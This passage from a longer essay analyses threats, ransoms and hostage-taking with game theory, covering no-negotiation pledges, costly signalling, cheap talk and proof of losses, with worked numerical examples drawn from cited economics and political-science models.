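If *a* is zero, the criminals get nothing, because the victim knows they would accept any offer. If *a* is one half and the loss is 100, they can get 33. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that criminals who allow no counter-offers could get nearly the whole loss. The basic game, which has no counter-offers, shows this, but the formula does not, since it keeps the demand below half the loss for any *a* below 1.

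Criminals who attack repeatedly can build the reputation that Selten's model assumes, but they need to be known for returning files as well as for destroying them. If a victim thinks there is a 20% chance that the files will not come back after payment, the criminals' best demand falls by 20%. Criminals could save effort by keeping the money without returning the files, but victims who expected this would not pay. Cartwright and colleagues report that the ransomware CryptoWall had a good reputation for returning files, while people learned from the publicity about WannaCry and NotPetya that paying was pointless. They add that victims may post online that their files were destroyed without mentioning that they had made a low offer, which makes it hard for criminals to build a reputation for being tough but fair.

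### Vows never to negotiate

Governments try to get the benefits of a reputation for refusing by vowing in advance never to negotiate with hostage-takers. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself this way. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, and if they take hostages, the government decides whether to concede.

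The government does not know in advance how much it would lose by refusing, because that depends on who the hostages are. Suppose it would lose 60 by conceding, and its loss from refusing is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Its expected loss from refusing is then 50, so before any kidnapping it sincerely prefers to refuse everyone, but 40% of the time it will find after a kidnapping that it would lose more by refusing than by conceding. If the kidnappers value the concession at 60 and an attempt uses resources they value at 20, they expect to win 24 (40% of 60) and so gain by attacking, whatever the government has announced. If guards stop half of all attempts, the kidnappers expect to win 12 and do not attack.

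According to Sandler and Arce, the policy works only if four conditions hold:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- The government has no uncertainty about what a refusal will cost it.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
- The government spends enough on protection to prevent successful attacks.

They doubt that any of the conditions holds in practice. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its policy, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren taken at Maalot in 1974. A constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding could make the pledge more binding. But a group that values the publicity from a kidnapping at more than the 20 it spends would still attack a government that was certain to refuse.

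Lapan and Sandler also consider how conceding damages a government's reputation over several periods. This damage gives the government a reason to refuse even when it would otherwise concede, since later kidnappers can learn from what it does. In an earlier model that Sandler and Arce describe, terrorists estimate what a government will give from what it gave before. So when a government breaks a pledge, they learn both that those particular hostages were valuable and that the government breaks its pledges when the hostages are valuable enough. The second lesson gives them a reason to look for more valuable hostages.

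### Why companies do not refuse for each other

A government that faces many kidnappers benefits later from having refused earlier ones, but most ransomware victims don't get this benefit because the next victim is usually someone else. In the example with threats of 30, refusing costs an ordinary company 20 more than paying. If its refusal made attacks on 99 other companies slightly rarer, saving each an average of 1, the 100 companies together would gain 79, but the one that refused would still be 20 worse off. A company that expects only one attack therefore pays, like the target facing the last threatener.

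Cartwright and colleagues find the same problem with protection. In their version of the Lapan and Sandler model, a victim can spend money to make an attack more likely to fail. Criminals who expect a ransom of *C* after a successful attack, and lose *F* from a failed one, attack unless the chance of failure is at least

*C*/(*C* + *F*).

If a failed attack costs the criminals as much as the ransom would bring in, stopping half of all attacks is enough to deter them. If the ransom is 100 and a failure costs only 1, the victim has to stop 99% of attacks. Emailing thousands of people is closer to this second case. A company that stops enough attacks may also deter criminals from attacking its neighbours, but it has no reason to count that benefit when it sets its security budget. Cartwright and colleagues therefore suggest subsidising security and backups, or requiring them by law.

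A law against paying would address the same problem by giving every company an excuse to refuse, like the one the old English law against paying coastal pirates provided. But criminals would still test whether companies obeyed it. If companies could pay secretly, those with the most to lose would be the most tempted, and the criminals would learn which companies these were while the public record showed only refusals.

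### What happens after concessions

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often each had made concessions, and used a statistical model that lets the underlying rate of kidnapping change at certain dates. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

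These effects are large and in the direction the theory predicts. But concessions can lead to more kidnappings even if terrorists learn nothing about the government from them. A ransom of a few million dollars pays for guards, vehicles and hiding places, and a released prisoner may organise the next kidnapping. Both are still reasons not to concede. Groups that are good at holding hostages may also both win more concessions and take more hostages, in which case concessions cause less of the increase than the estimates suggest.

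The estimates also concern concessions, whereas a no-concessions policy is a promise not to make them. A government that promises to refuse and later gives in may get the extra kidnappings that follow concessions without the deterrence its promise was meant to provide. A government that keeps its promise may still gain little if kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they find and learn their nationality later. Its refusals would then make kidnapping less profitable in general, but other countries' citizens would share the benefit, as other companies do when one refuses to pay a ransomware group.

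Critics of refusal also dispute the assumption that terrorists kidnap mainly for what governments will give them. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 article that argues for paying, says that most terrorist kidnappings begin with political demands and that kidnappers usually ask for money later, as a second choice. ISIS made no ransom demand for its 17 hostages in Syria until at least November 2013, many months after capturing them. It reportedly asked for 100 million euros for one of them, the journalist James Foley, which the article takes as a sign that ISIS was not very interested in being paid. If so, a reputation for refusing ransoms would have done little to protect him. But the enormous demand could also have been an opening bid, and political demands still seek concessions. The critics' argument is strongest where the group would have gained from the kidnapping even if every government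 had refused.

Refusing to pay also harms hostages already taken. The Atlas Institute (2020) cites research by Mellon and colleagues to support the view that hostages from countries that refuse to pay fare worse than others. The theory of reputation predicts this, because a target must let some threats be carried out to show that it never pays. The comparison does not settle whether the policy saves lives overall, because the people it saves from being kidnapped do not appear in any count of hostages. The comparison may also misstate how much the policy harms hostages, because groups that hate a particular country may treat its citizens worse for reasons unrelated to ransoms.

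## Costly signals and mere words from the target

Refusing a demand can discourage later threats because refusal hurts, and an ordinary target would often rather give in. A target that would lose little if the threat were carried out can use the same idea within a single threat, by doing something that a target with more to lose would not copy. This works only if a high-loss target would lose more from the act than it would save by passing for a low-loss one, and the low-loss target loses less from the act than it gains when the threatener believes it.

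### Enduring part of the harm

Holding out while some of the threatened harm happens can meet both conditions, because the same harm is worse for one target than for the other. In the two-value example, the loss is 40 or 100. Suppose the harm builds up gradually, and whenever the two sides settle, the target pays half of the loss the threatener believes is still to come. If they settle at once, a target known to have a loss of 100 pays 50, and one known to have a loss of 40 pays 20. The high-loss target would therefore save 30 by passing for the low-loss one.

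Now suppose the threatener takes a target for low-loss only if it has held out until a fraction *t* of the harm has happened. A high-loss target that imitates this suffers 100*t* and then pays 20(1 − *t*), which comes to

100*t* + 20(1 − *t*) = 20 + 80*t*.

This reaches 50 when *t* is 37.5%, so at that point a high-loss target no longer gains by imitating a low-loss one. A low-loss target that endures 37.5% of the harm loses 15 and then pays 12.5, for a total of 27.5. If the threatener had mistaken it for a high-loss target and demanded 50, it would have refused and lost 40. The signal therefore saves it 12.5, but it would have paid only 20 if the threatener had known its loss from the start.

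Throwing away money would not work here. A given sum costs both types the same, so the low-loss target would have to throw away 30 to deter imitation. It would then pay 20, losing 50 in total, which is worse than refusing.

The signal is also useless if a settlement costs the target the whole of its believed remaining loss. A low-loss target that endures a fraction *t* of the harm and then settles bears 40*t* + 40(1 − *t*), which is always 40, the same as if it had refused. To deter the high-loss target from imitating it, it would have to endure all of the harm. If settlements take 80% of the remaining loss, the low-loss target has to endure about 71% of the harm and bears 37.6, so it saves only 2.4. A target therefore has a reason to prove that it would lose little only if it has some bargaining power.

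### Staying silent for a while

The simplest way to hold out is not to answer. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) found that when bargainers wait to signal their strength, the delay persists even as the minimum time between offers becomes very short.

In the example, the low-loss target has to endure 37.5% of the harm even if messages take only a second to arrive, because the figure depends only on the two losses and on how a settlement divides them. This is an important difference from the models of falling demands, where the harm shrinks as the threatener can make new demands more quickly.

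However, the target has to be out of reach for the whole period. If only low-loss targets go silent, the threatener knows after an hour what the silence means, and both sides would gain by settling immediately. But if they did, a high-loss target could go silent for an hour too. A family might therefore switch off its phone, which is safe only if the threatener knows that it is off and does not take the silence for an insult. (The slave owners of Algiers seem to have drawn the same conclusion from delays that were partly accidental.)

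The threatener may have secrets as well, such as how much it costs to guard a hostage. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, constructs an equilibrium in which a buyer and a seller both have private information and signal it by waiting. Whoever expects to gain more from a deal is more impatient and concedes earlier. They trade whenever there is something to gain, but only after a costly delay. In a threat, the harm would mount while each side tried to appear able to wait.

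Waiting is harder for a target when the threatener has another use for what it holds. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* studies a seller who can break off and sell on the open market. This option can limit how far a buyer with a low valuation can signal it by delaying, and it may leave the seller worse off. Similarly, if a ransomware group could sell stolen data elsewhere, its victims may not dare to stay silent long enough to show that they value the data little. The group may then find it harder to tell which victims would pay a high price.

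### When nobody signals

Targets may also send no signal. If every target in the two-value example settles immediately, the threatener learns nothing and puts the average loss at 70, so a settlement costs 35. Both types pay, since 35 is less than either loss. This is a pooling equilibrium as long as the threatener would not revise its estimate for a target that unexpectedly held out, because holding out would then only add to the target's losses.

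| Two-value example, settlements take half | Everyone settles at once | Low-loss target endures 37.5% first |
|---|---|---|
| Target with a loss of 40 bears | 35 | 27.5 |
| Target with a loss of 100 bears | 35 | 50 |
| Threatener receives on average | 35 | 31.25 |
| Harm suffered on average | 0 | 7.5 |

Only the low-loss target prefers the signal to pooling, in which all types act alike. A target that did not yet know its own type would prefer pooling, and so would the threatener.

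Bayes' rule does not determine what the threatener should think after an act that nobody was expected to choose, so theorists have proposed refinements, extra rules about which beliefs are reasonable. Under the best known, Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion (1987), the threatener considers which types of target could possibly gain from the unexpected act. If a high-loss target endured 20% of the harm, it would bear 36 even if the threatener then took it for low-loss, but it bears only 35 by pooling. A low-loss target would bear 24. Only a low-loss target could gain by enduring the harm, so the threatener should conclude that a target who does so is low-loss, and the criterion rules out the pooling equilibrium.

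An objection usually credited to Stiglitz is that this reasoning leaves out a step. If low-loss targets are expected to hold out, then a target that settles at once must be high-loss and will pay 50. A high-loss target would then also prefer to endure 20% of the harm and bear 36 rather than pay 50, so holding out that long doesn't show that a target is low-loss.

The criterion's prediction is also the same however rare high-loss targets are. If one target in a hundred has a loss of 100, each target bears 20.3 under pooling. The criterion still predicts that the other 99 will endure 37.5% of the harm, and bear 27.5 each, to avoid being confused with the hundredth, which is hard to believe. Admati and Perry's prediction of delay also depends on a refinement. For some parameter values, delay occurs in the only equilibrium whose beliefs satisfy what they call an intuitive restriction, but a reader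 who rejects the restriction need not accept the prediction.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Burning money failed in the two-value example because the high-loss target had more to gain from being believed. It can succeed when the types differ in how much they value what the threatener demands. Suppose the threatener demands a prisoner from a government that would lose 80 from an attack and values the prisoner at either 50 or 90. The soft government (50) would release him, while the firm one (90) would refuse and lose 80. Being left alone is therefore worth 50 to the soft government and 80 to the firm one, so the firm one would be willing to burn more money.

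Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which it has to pay for whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it breaks its commitment. The usual example is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind. Tying hands serves them better on average but carries a greater risk of war.

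The prisoner example shows how this can happen. Suppose soft and firm governments are equally common, and three quarters of kidnappers will stay away if they are sure the government will refuse. The rest attack anyway, perhaps for publicity. A soft government that could pass for firm would avoid three quarters of its loss of 50, or 37.5, so a firm government has to spend that much in advance to set itself apart. Its total loss is then 37.5 plus a quarter of 80, or 57.5, instead of 80.

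If a government instead stakes 40 on never releasing the prisoner, even a soft one will refuse, because giving in would now mean losing 90. Both kinds of government scare off three quarters of the kidnappers and lose only 20 on average. But the remaining quarter still come, and soft governments then suffer attacks they would have avoided by conceding, so carried-out threats are twice as common. A stake of 10 would be too small to stop a soft government from giving in when challenged, but the government would willingly make it if that kept most kidnappers away. Since both kinds would make the stake, kidnappers would learn nothing from it.

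Real measures often have effects beyond their cost. Mobilizing costs a state money, but it also raises the chance of winning, which changes what the state will later want to do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models both effects and finds that bluffing is then possible in equilibrium. Similarly, a company's spending on backups suggests that it would refuse a ransom, and also lowers its loss from refusing.

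It is also unclear how often governments can or will tie their hands. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid doing so in practice.

### Committing to a rule for signalling

A state might not have to choose between expensive displays and tying its hands. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, ask what happens if a state can commit to a signalling rule before it learns how much it cares about the issue. The rule sets which costly action the state will take for each possible level of resolve. The state can't break the rule, but it stays free to fight or back down if someone challenges it.

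A signal's cost ordinarily stops a weak state from copying it. Here the rule prevents copying, so the actions only have to look different, and the state can use the least costly visible one. If that action costs 1 in the prisoner example, a firm government bears a cost of 21 instead of 57.5.

| Prisoner example | Firm government spends 37.5 | Every government stakes 40 | Rule with an act costing 1 |
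|---|---|---|---|
| Soft government bears | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Firm government bears | 57.5 | 20 | 21 |
| Chance of a carried-out threat | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

The cheapest rule may also reverse the meaning of the signal. If a government is more likely to be firm than soft, it spends less on average by doing nothing when it is firm and spending a little when it is soft. If four governments in five are firm, average spending is 0.2 instead of 0.8. An outsider who knows the rule takes inaction as a sign of firmness.

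Sawada and colleagues find that the state still does better with large audience costs than with such a rule. If it can create only small audience costs, which they consider more realistic, it does better with the rule, however likely it is to be firm, and the rule also leads to less war. The rule is better than small audience costs because it avoids the kind of bluffing that the stake of 10 encouraged. They also find that being able to create somewhat larger audience costs can make a state worse off if the costs are still too small to stop bluffing and weak states end up incurring them.

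These results assume that the state does better on average when others know its resolve than when they have to guess. This is often true in deterrence but need not be true for a target bargaining over money. In the two-value example with settlements at half the loss, the target pays 35 on average whether its loss is known or hidden. A rule that reveals its loss would gain the target nothing, and the signal would add a small cost.

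Making the commitment is the greater difficulty. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems, and point to the American DEFCON scale, which links levels of threat to prepared military measures. But DEFCON responds to dangers abroad, while the proposed rule would have to respond to how much the government privately cares. A soft government would want to report that it was firm, so a kidnapper would have to trust officials not to do so. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a state that can sometimes depart from its rule for later work.

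### Signals, indices and pretended weakness

Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), separates signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between the two sides, such as a diplomatic note, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest party. An index carries its own evidence because observers believe it is tied to what a party can do or really wants. When a father promises kidnappers that he will not pay, the promise is a signal, and any crack they hear in his voice is an index.

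An index is useful to the threatener only while the target does not control it. A father who knows that the kidnappers are listening for a tremor in his voice can have someone calmer take the call. What economists call a costly signal works even if the target knows what the threatener is looking for. Even when everyone knows why a low-loss target is holding out, a high-loss target will not find it worthwhile to do the same.

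A missing signal is harder to interpret, because a strong party may have a reason to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts from China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders concluded that China would not fight, partly because it had made none of the visible preparations they expected. In late November, their command estimated that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, who marched along mountain roads and hid by day. A public mobilization might have deterred the American advance, but if it hadn't, American aircraft could have attacked the Chinese forces before they were ready.

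In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or goes to war. Before fighting, the second side may pay for extra preparations, which are worth the cost only against a strong opponent. If the first side is strong, making a large demand reveals its strength. It gets better terms if the second side accepts, but faces a prepared enemy if the second side refuses. So a strong first side sometimes makes the same modest demand that a weak one would.

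Suppose preparing costs the second side 10, and shifts the expected result of a war in its favour by 30 against a strong opponent and by 5 against a weak one. It prepares if it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above

(10 − 5)/(30 − 5) = 20%.

If strong and weak opponents are equally common, a strong one can imitate the weak demand a quarter of the time without raising the other side's suspicion above 20%, the threshold at which it prepares. If the shift against a strong opponent is 55 instead of 30, the threshold falls to 10% and the strong opponent can feign weakness only about 11% of the time. Strong opponents deceive less often when surprise does more damage, because the other side prepares at a lower level of suspicion.

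The model has other equilibria, including one in which the strong party always reveals itself. Slantchev prefers the equilibria with feints partly because they give the party making the demand a higher payoff, which is a different reason from the one behind the intuitive criterion. Still, the motive for feigning weakness seems general. A government planning to storm a building where kidnappers hold hostages has a strong reason to bargain as if it were desperate to pay, because captors who expected a raid would move the hostages or guard them more closely. A threatener therefore cannot safely treat pleading as proof that it will be paid.

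### Why "I do not care" carries no information

Most targets would rather make a claim than suffer to prove it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) show when such statements can still be informative. In their example, a company wants to give a job applicant, Sally, a job that suits her ability. If she would dislike a job that did not suit her, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she would claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

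A target facing a demand for money is in the second position, so its statement "I do not care" is as uninformative as prewar announcements in Fearon's earlier model.

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model covers the cases in between. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the company sets her duties to match the average ability it expects, and she wants it to overestimate her by 10 points. She can't credibly state a number, because she would add 10 and the company would subtract it. But she can credibly say whether she is above or below 30, and the company then expects 65 or 15. If her ability is exactly 30, she wants it to expect 40, which is equally far from both. If her ability is 25, she wants it to expect 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65. She therefore admits to being below 30, because the only exaggeration available, claiming to be above 30, would get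 her duties that are much too hard.

If she wanted the company to overestimate her by 25 points or more, the company would learn nothing from what she said. The target's case is more extreme, because it is tempted to understate its loss by any amount, however large.

Even where talk could convey information, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores it and the speaker may as well talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when both sides share a language and have no reason to lie. They also note that people in bargaining experiments achieve more through talk than theory allows, and suggest that some tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. A kidnapper may therefore learn something from what a frightened family says, though an experienced negotiator will not reveal information this way.

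### When words affect more than the price

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, describe a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and can say whether they are keen before they name prices. A buyer who claims to be keen gets a worse price but makes the negotiations more likely to continue. Only buyers with a lot to gain accept this trade-off. Talk can matter here because it affects both the chance of a deal and its terms, and buyers differ in how they weigh the two.

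A threat can have the same structure. Suppose that, in the two-value example, a target that says "I care" settles for 50. One that says "I do not care" faces a chance *h* that the threatener stops bargaining and does the harm, and otherwise settles for 20. A high-loss target that denies caring then loses 100*h* + 20(1 − *h*) on average. This is the earlier formula, except that the target risks the whole harm instead of suffering part of it for sure. The high-loss target therefore tells the truth once *h* reaches 37.5%, where the average loss from denying equals the 50 it would settle for.

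The threatener must also be willing to break off that often. A kidnapper who would gladly take 20 will not kill a hostage just to keep the family's words meaningful. He might do it if guarding the hostage until the money arrived cost him about as much as he would be paid, but otherwise the words lose their meaning again.

Field evidence for this kind of exchange comes from ordinary trade. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than other items but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that impatient sellers choose round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale. The equivalent in a threat is a family admitting that it will pay well for a fast release. This is easier to believe than a claim not to care,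 because a family in no hurry would gain little from such an admission.

### Saying which of two harms is worse

A target that can't credibly say how much it would lose might still hope to be believed about which of two harms it fears more. For example, the blackmailer might have to choose between the warehouse and the letter, knowing that the target would lose 100 from one and 40 from the other, but not which is which.

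Suppose one statement made the threatener more likely to threaten the warehouse than another did. A target that dreaded the fire more would choose the statement that made the fire less likely, and a target that dreaded publication more would choose the other. The threatener could then infer which harm was worse for the target and threaten that one, which is the opposite of what the target had hoped. In equilibrium, every statement must therefore leave him equally likely to threaten the warehouse, so the target's words do not help him. Farrell and Rabin mention this kind of case, in which the speaker wants the listener to believe the opposite of the truth, and remark that it is no worse for communication than a case in which what the speaker wants the listener to believe is unrelated to the truth.

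The earlier calculation about pointing to the wrong asset left open how often a threatener would see through the ruse. If the target uses only words and the two assets are equally likely to be the more valuable one, he would see through it half the time, so the ruse works exactly as well as silence. Being able to threaten each asset separately doesn't give him more reason to believe the target, because the target still gains by lying. A truthful target would pay 100 to save one asset and 40 to save the other. A target that convinced him the values were reversed would pay 40 to save the more valuable asset and lose the other, worth 40, rather than pay 100 for it, so its total loss would be 80 instead of 140.

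States sometimes admit which of two issues matters less to them. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) quotes Kennedy telling Khrushchev in 1961 that they were "not now talking about Laos," when he wanted to be believed about Berlin. In Trager's example, a state makes threats over two issues and has a 60% chance of being willing to fight over each. If it says only the first is worth fighting for, its adversary becomes certain it would fight over that issue and concedes it. If it says both are, the adversary's estimate of the chance that it will fight unless it gets both rises from 36% to 69%. The adversary can believe these statements because a state that named the wrong issue would win the concession it wanted less.

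In Trager's argument, the threatener speaks and names what it wants. A target that names the harm it fears most invites that harm, but it can apply Trager's reasoning to what it would have to give up. Suppose the target would lose 80 from an attack, and the threatener would be equally happy with a prisoner or a strip of land. The target values one at 30 and the other at 90, and only the target knows which is which. Say the prisoner is the one it values at 30. If it truthfully says that it could give up the prisoner but never the land, the threatener asks for the prisoner and gets him. If it lies, the threatener asks for the land, the target refuses, and it loses 80. If the target said nothing, the threatener would ask for the wrong thing half the time.

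The threatener could use what it learns to demand money as well as the prisoner, up to a total of 80, and the target would then be no better off for having told the truth. The statement also stops being believable if the threatener much prefers the land and the target would surrender it to avoid the attack. A target that valued the land at 70, for example, would be in this position and would have every reason to claim that it could never give the land up.

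## Proof of values, and what silence reveals

A threatener has no reason to believe a target that merely claims to care little, because every target can say the same. Some targets can prove that they would lose little. For example, a company could restore its files from backups while an outside auditor watches, which a company without working backups could not do. Economists call such proof hard evidence, meaning that a target can present it or withhold it but cannot forge it. When proof is possible, the threatener can also learn from silence, because it will wonder why the target has shown nothing.

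### Unravelling, and why it stalls

In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each took this reasoning to its limit, in an argument known as unravelling. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, sellers can prove the value for free, and buyers pay the average value they expect. If nobody proves anything, every car sells for 50, so sellers of cars worth more than 50 gain by proving it. Buyers then conclude that an unproven car is worth between 0 and 50 and pay 25 for it, so sellers of cars worth more than 25 also offer proof. This continues until only the owner of a worthless car has no reason to offer proof.

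A threat can unravel in the same way if proof gets the target a better settlement. In the two-value example, suppose a target pays half of the loss the threatener believes it faces. If everyone stays silent, everyone pays 35. A low-loss target offers proof of its loss of 40 because it then pays only 20. Silence then reveals a loss of 100, and a silent target pays 50. Proof also spares the low-loss target from enduring part of the harm to distinguish itself, which left it with harm and a settlement totaling 27.5.

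The argument fails when the threatener demands the whole loss, because no target then gains by being the first to prove its loss. In the even-spread example, a target that proves a loss of 20 faces a demand of 20 and pays it. If it stays silent and the threatener demands 50, it refuses and suffers harm worth 20, so it loses 20 either way. A target with a loss above 50 would pay more if it proved its loss than if it stayed silent.

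Giving the target some bargaining power doesn't necessarily restart unravelling. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a case where chance decides which side makes the final offer. Suppose the target makes that offer half the time and pays nothing when it does. A target that would lose 20 if the threat is carried out loses 10 on average if it proves this, because it pays 20 the other half of the time. It also loses 10 on average if it stays silent and refuses any demand above 20. Unravelling can start only if proof gets some target better terms than it could secure by refusing.

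### Four cases

The benefit of proof to targets depends on how precise the proof has to be. The table gives averages for the even-spread example when carrying out a threat costs the threatener nothing. The threatener sees any proof, chooses a demand, and then commits to it. Savings are relative to the 50 that targets would pay on average if the threatener knew every target's loss.

| Even-spread example | Target saves | Threatener gets | Lost in carried-out threats |
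|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| All-or-nothing proof | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Proof of ranges | 16.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Target's best case under any information | 25 | 25 | 0 |

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) models a shop whose customers can prove what a product is worth to them, and the second and third rows follow that model. With all-or-nothing proof, a target can prove its exact loss or show nothing. The table assumes that a target offers proof if it would lose the same either way. Targets with losses below 50 then prove them and pay the full amount of the loss, while the rest stay silent and pay 50. No threat is carried out, but the threatener gets the entire benefit.

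No equilibrium with all-or-nothing proof is better than this for any target. If silence led to a demand of only 40, every target with a loss above 40 would stay silent, since it would pay more if it proved its loss. The threatener would then raise the demand to 50, which would still be the most profitable.

Some equilibria are worse for targets. If the threatener takes silence as a sign that the loss is 100, it demands 100 from anyone who stays silent. Targets then do no better by staying silent than by proving their losses, and if they all prove them, they save nothing. The same reasoning supports any demand on silent targets between 50 and 100. At 70, for example, targets save 4.5 on average.

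A threatener that can commit to a discount can bring about nearly the worst of these outcomes by announcing that it will demand 99% of any proven loss and 100 from anyone who offers no proof. Every target with something to lose then gains by proving its loss, and the threatener collects 49.5 on average. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman rule this out by assuming that the seller sets its price only after seeing the proof.

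### Proving a range

Targets do better if they can prove that their loss lies in a range without showing where. In the equilibrium that Ali, Lewis and Vasserman call Zeno's Partition, targets with losses from 50 to 100 prove that range, those with losses from 25 to 50 prove that one, and so on, with each group half as wide as the one above. The threatener demands the lowest loss in each group, and everyone pays. The average payment is

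50 × 1/2 + 25 × 1/4 + 12.5 × 1/8 + … = 33.3.

In the group from 25 to 50, the threatener could demand 30 instead of 25. It would get 5 more from four fifths of the group, but lose 25 from the other fifth, so it would collect less overall.

A target with a loss of 30 has no reason to leave this group. It cannot prove that its loss is below 25. If it proves a loss of exactly 30, it pays 30 instead of 25. If it proves some other range, such as 20 to 30, the threatener assumes the highest loss in that range and demands 30. A target with a loss of 25 also gains nothing by leaving, because it would still pay 25. In the car market, by contrast, the seller of the best car in any group gains by leaving it.

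Targets only need to prove an upper limit on their loss. If a target proves that its loss is at most 50 and offers nothing more, the threatener concludes that the target could not prove a loss below 25. Both sides then know that the loss is between 25 and 50, although the proof did not rule out a smaller loss.

When losses are evenly spread, no other equilibrium based on ranges saves targets more on average. If a group ran from 40 to 100, the threatener would demand 50 and targets with losses below that would refuse, so the lowest loss in a group must be at least half the highest. If the top group starts at 100*λ* and the groups below repeat the pattern on a smaller scale, the average payment is 100*λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is smallest when *λ* is one half, the lowest value allowed.

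Making the top group as wide as possible does not always give the lowest average payment. In an example adapted from the same work, the loss is 30, 60 or 90, with probabilities of just under one half, just over one third, and one sixth. If targets with losses of 60 and 90 form one group, they pay 60 each, and the average payment over all targets is about 45. If targets with a loss of 90 form their own group, they pay 90, but the threatener demands only 30 from the other two types, grouped together, and the average payment falls to 40.

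### The target's best case

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) considers every kind of information that a seller could have about its customers. In the even-spread example, its result gives three limits. Targets' savings cannot be negative. The threatener cannot get less than 25, since it can ignore the information and demand 50 from everyone. The two amounts cannot add up to more than 50. Every combination within these limits results from some information structure, meaning a rule for what the threatener learns about each target. Targets can therefore save at most 25, in which case the threatener also gets 25.

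The two-value example shows how this is possible. Suppose an intermediary knows each target's loss and follows a rule that the threatener understands. It identifies to the threatener one third of the targets with a loss of 100 and puts all the others in a mixed group. In this group, 40% of targets have a loss of 100, so demands of 40 and 100 are equally profitable. If the threatener demands 40, everyone in the group pays. The threatener still gets 50 on average, as it would with no information, but targets now save 20 on average instead of nothing. The saving arises because targets with a loss of 40 now pay instead of being harmed, but it goes to the high-loss targets in the mixed group, who pay 40 instead of 100.

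In the even-spread example, each group would contain just enough high-loss targets to make the threatener indifferent between demanding the lowest loss in the group and demanding 50. Because a demand of 50 is as good as any other in every group, the threatener's total gain is the same as if it demanded 50 from everyone. (Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’*, found counterexamples to a separate technical claim about replacing random prices with a fixed price in each group, and proposed a revised definition to repair it.)

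An intermediary may be hard to find, and targets would have good reason to lie to it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that targets can get as close as they like to any of these outcomes without an intermediary, provided they can prove any true statement about their loss and no single loss is too likely. The statement can describe any set of losses, not just a range. Suppose losses are whole numbers, and a target can prove that its loss is "between 30 and 49, or above 50 and ending in 3 or 8". The threatener's best demand from targets who prove this is 30. The remaining targets with losses of 50 or more pay 50, and those with losses below 30 form ranges as before. The average saving rises from 16.7 to about 18.

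The last digit lets targets with similar losses join different groups without anyone choosing at random. This is impossible when only two losses can occur. In the two-value example, two thirds of high-loss targets would have to join the mixed group, which pays 40, while the other third proved a loss of 100. But no target would volunteer to pay 100. If all the high-loss targets join the mixed group, half of its members have a loss of 100, and the threatener demands 100. Targets in this example therefore save nothing by their own proofs, however flexible those proofs are.

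Even when better equilibria exist, targets may be stuck in a bad one. A target that proves a range from 25 to 50 benefits only if the threatener expects others in that range to do the same. If the threatener expects everyone to prove an exact loss, it will treat the vaguer proof as an attempt to hide a loss of 50. An auditor or trade body could help create the expectation of ranges by issuing certificates only in standard bands. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang also consider targets with a very slight preference for telling the whole truth. Such targets prove their loss rather than refuse a demand and suffer the harm, so no threat is carried out. This does not determine how the two sides divide the gain.

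### Why better information can attract threats

Surprisingly, a target can gain when the threatener knows more. With proof of ranges, no target loses more than it would without proof, and nearly every target with a loss below 50 loses less. The threatener also gets more. Both can gain because the threatener no longer carries out threats against targets it has misjudged.

But a threatener that expects to get more will find more threats worth preparing. If preparation costs 30, a threatener that expects 25 makes no threat, while one that expects 33.3 does. The target then loses 33.3 on average because it is able to prove a range, since without that ability it would not have been threatened.

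For the following table, we assume that the cost of preparation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. The threatener knows this cost when it decides whether to make a threat, but learns about the target's loss only afterwards.

| Even-spread example | Chance of a threat | Target's loss if threatened | Target's loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 50% | 37.5 | 18.8 |
| All-or-nothing proof | 75% | 37.5 | 28.1 |
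| Proof of ranges | 67% | 33.3 | 22.2 |
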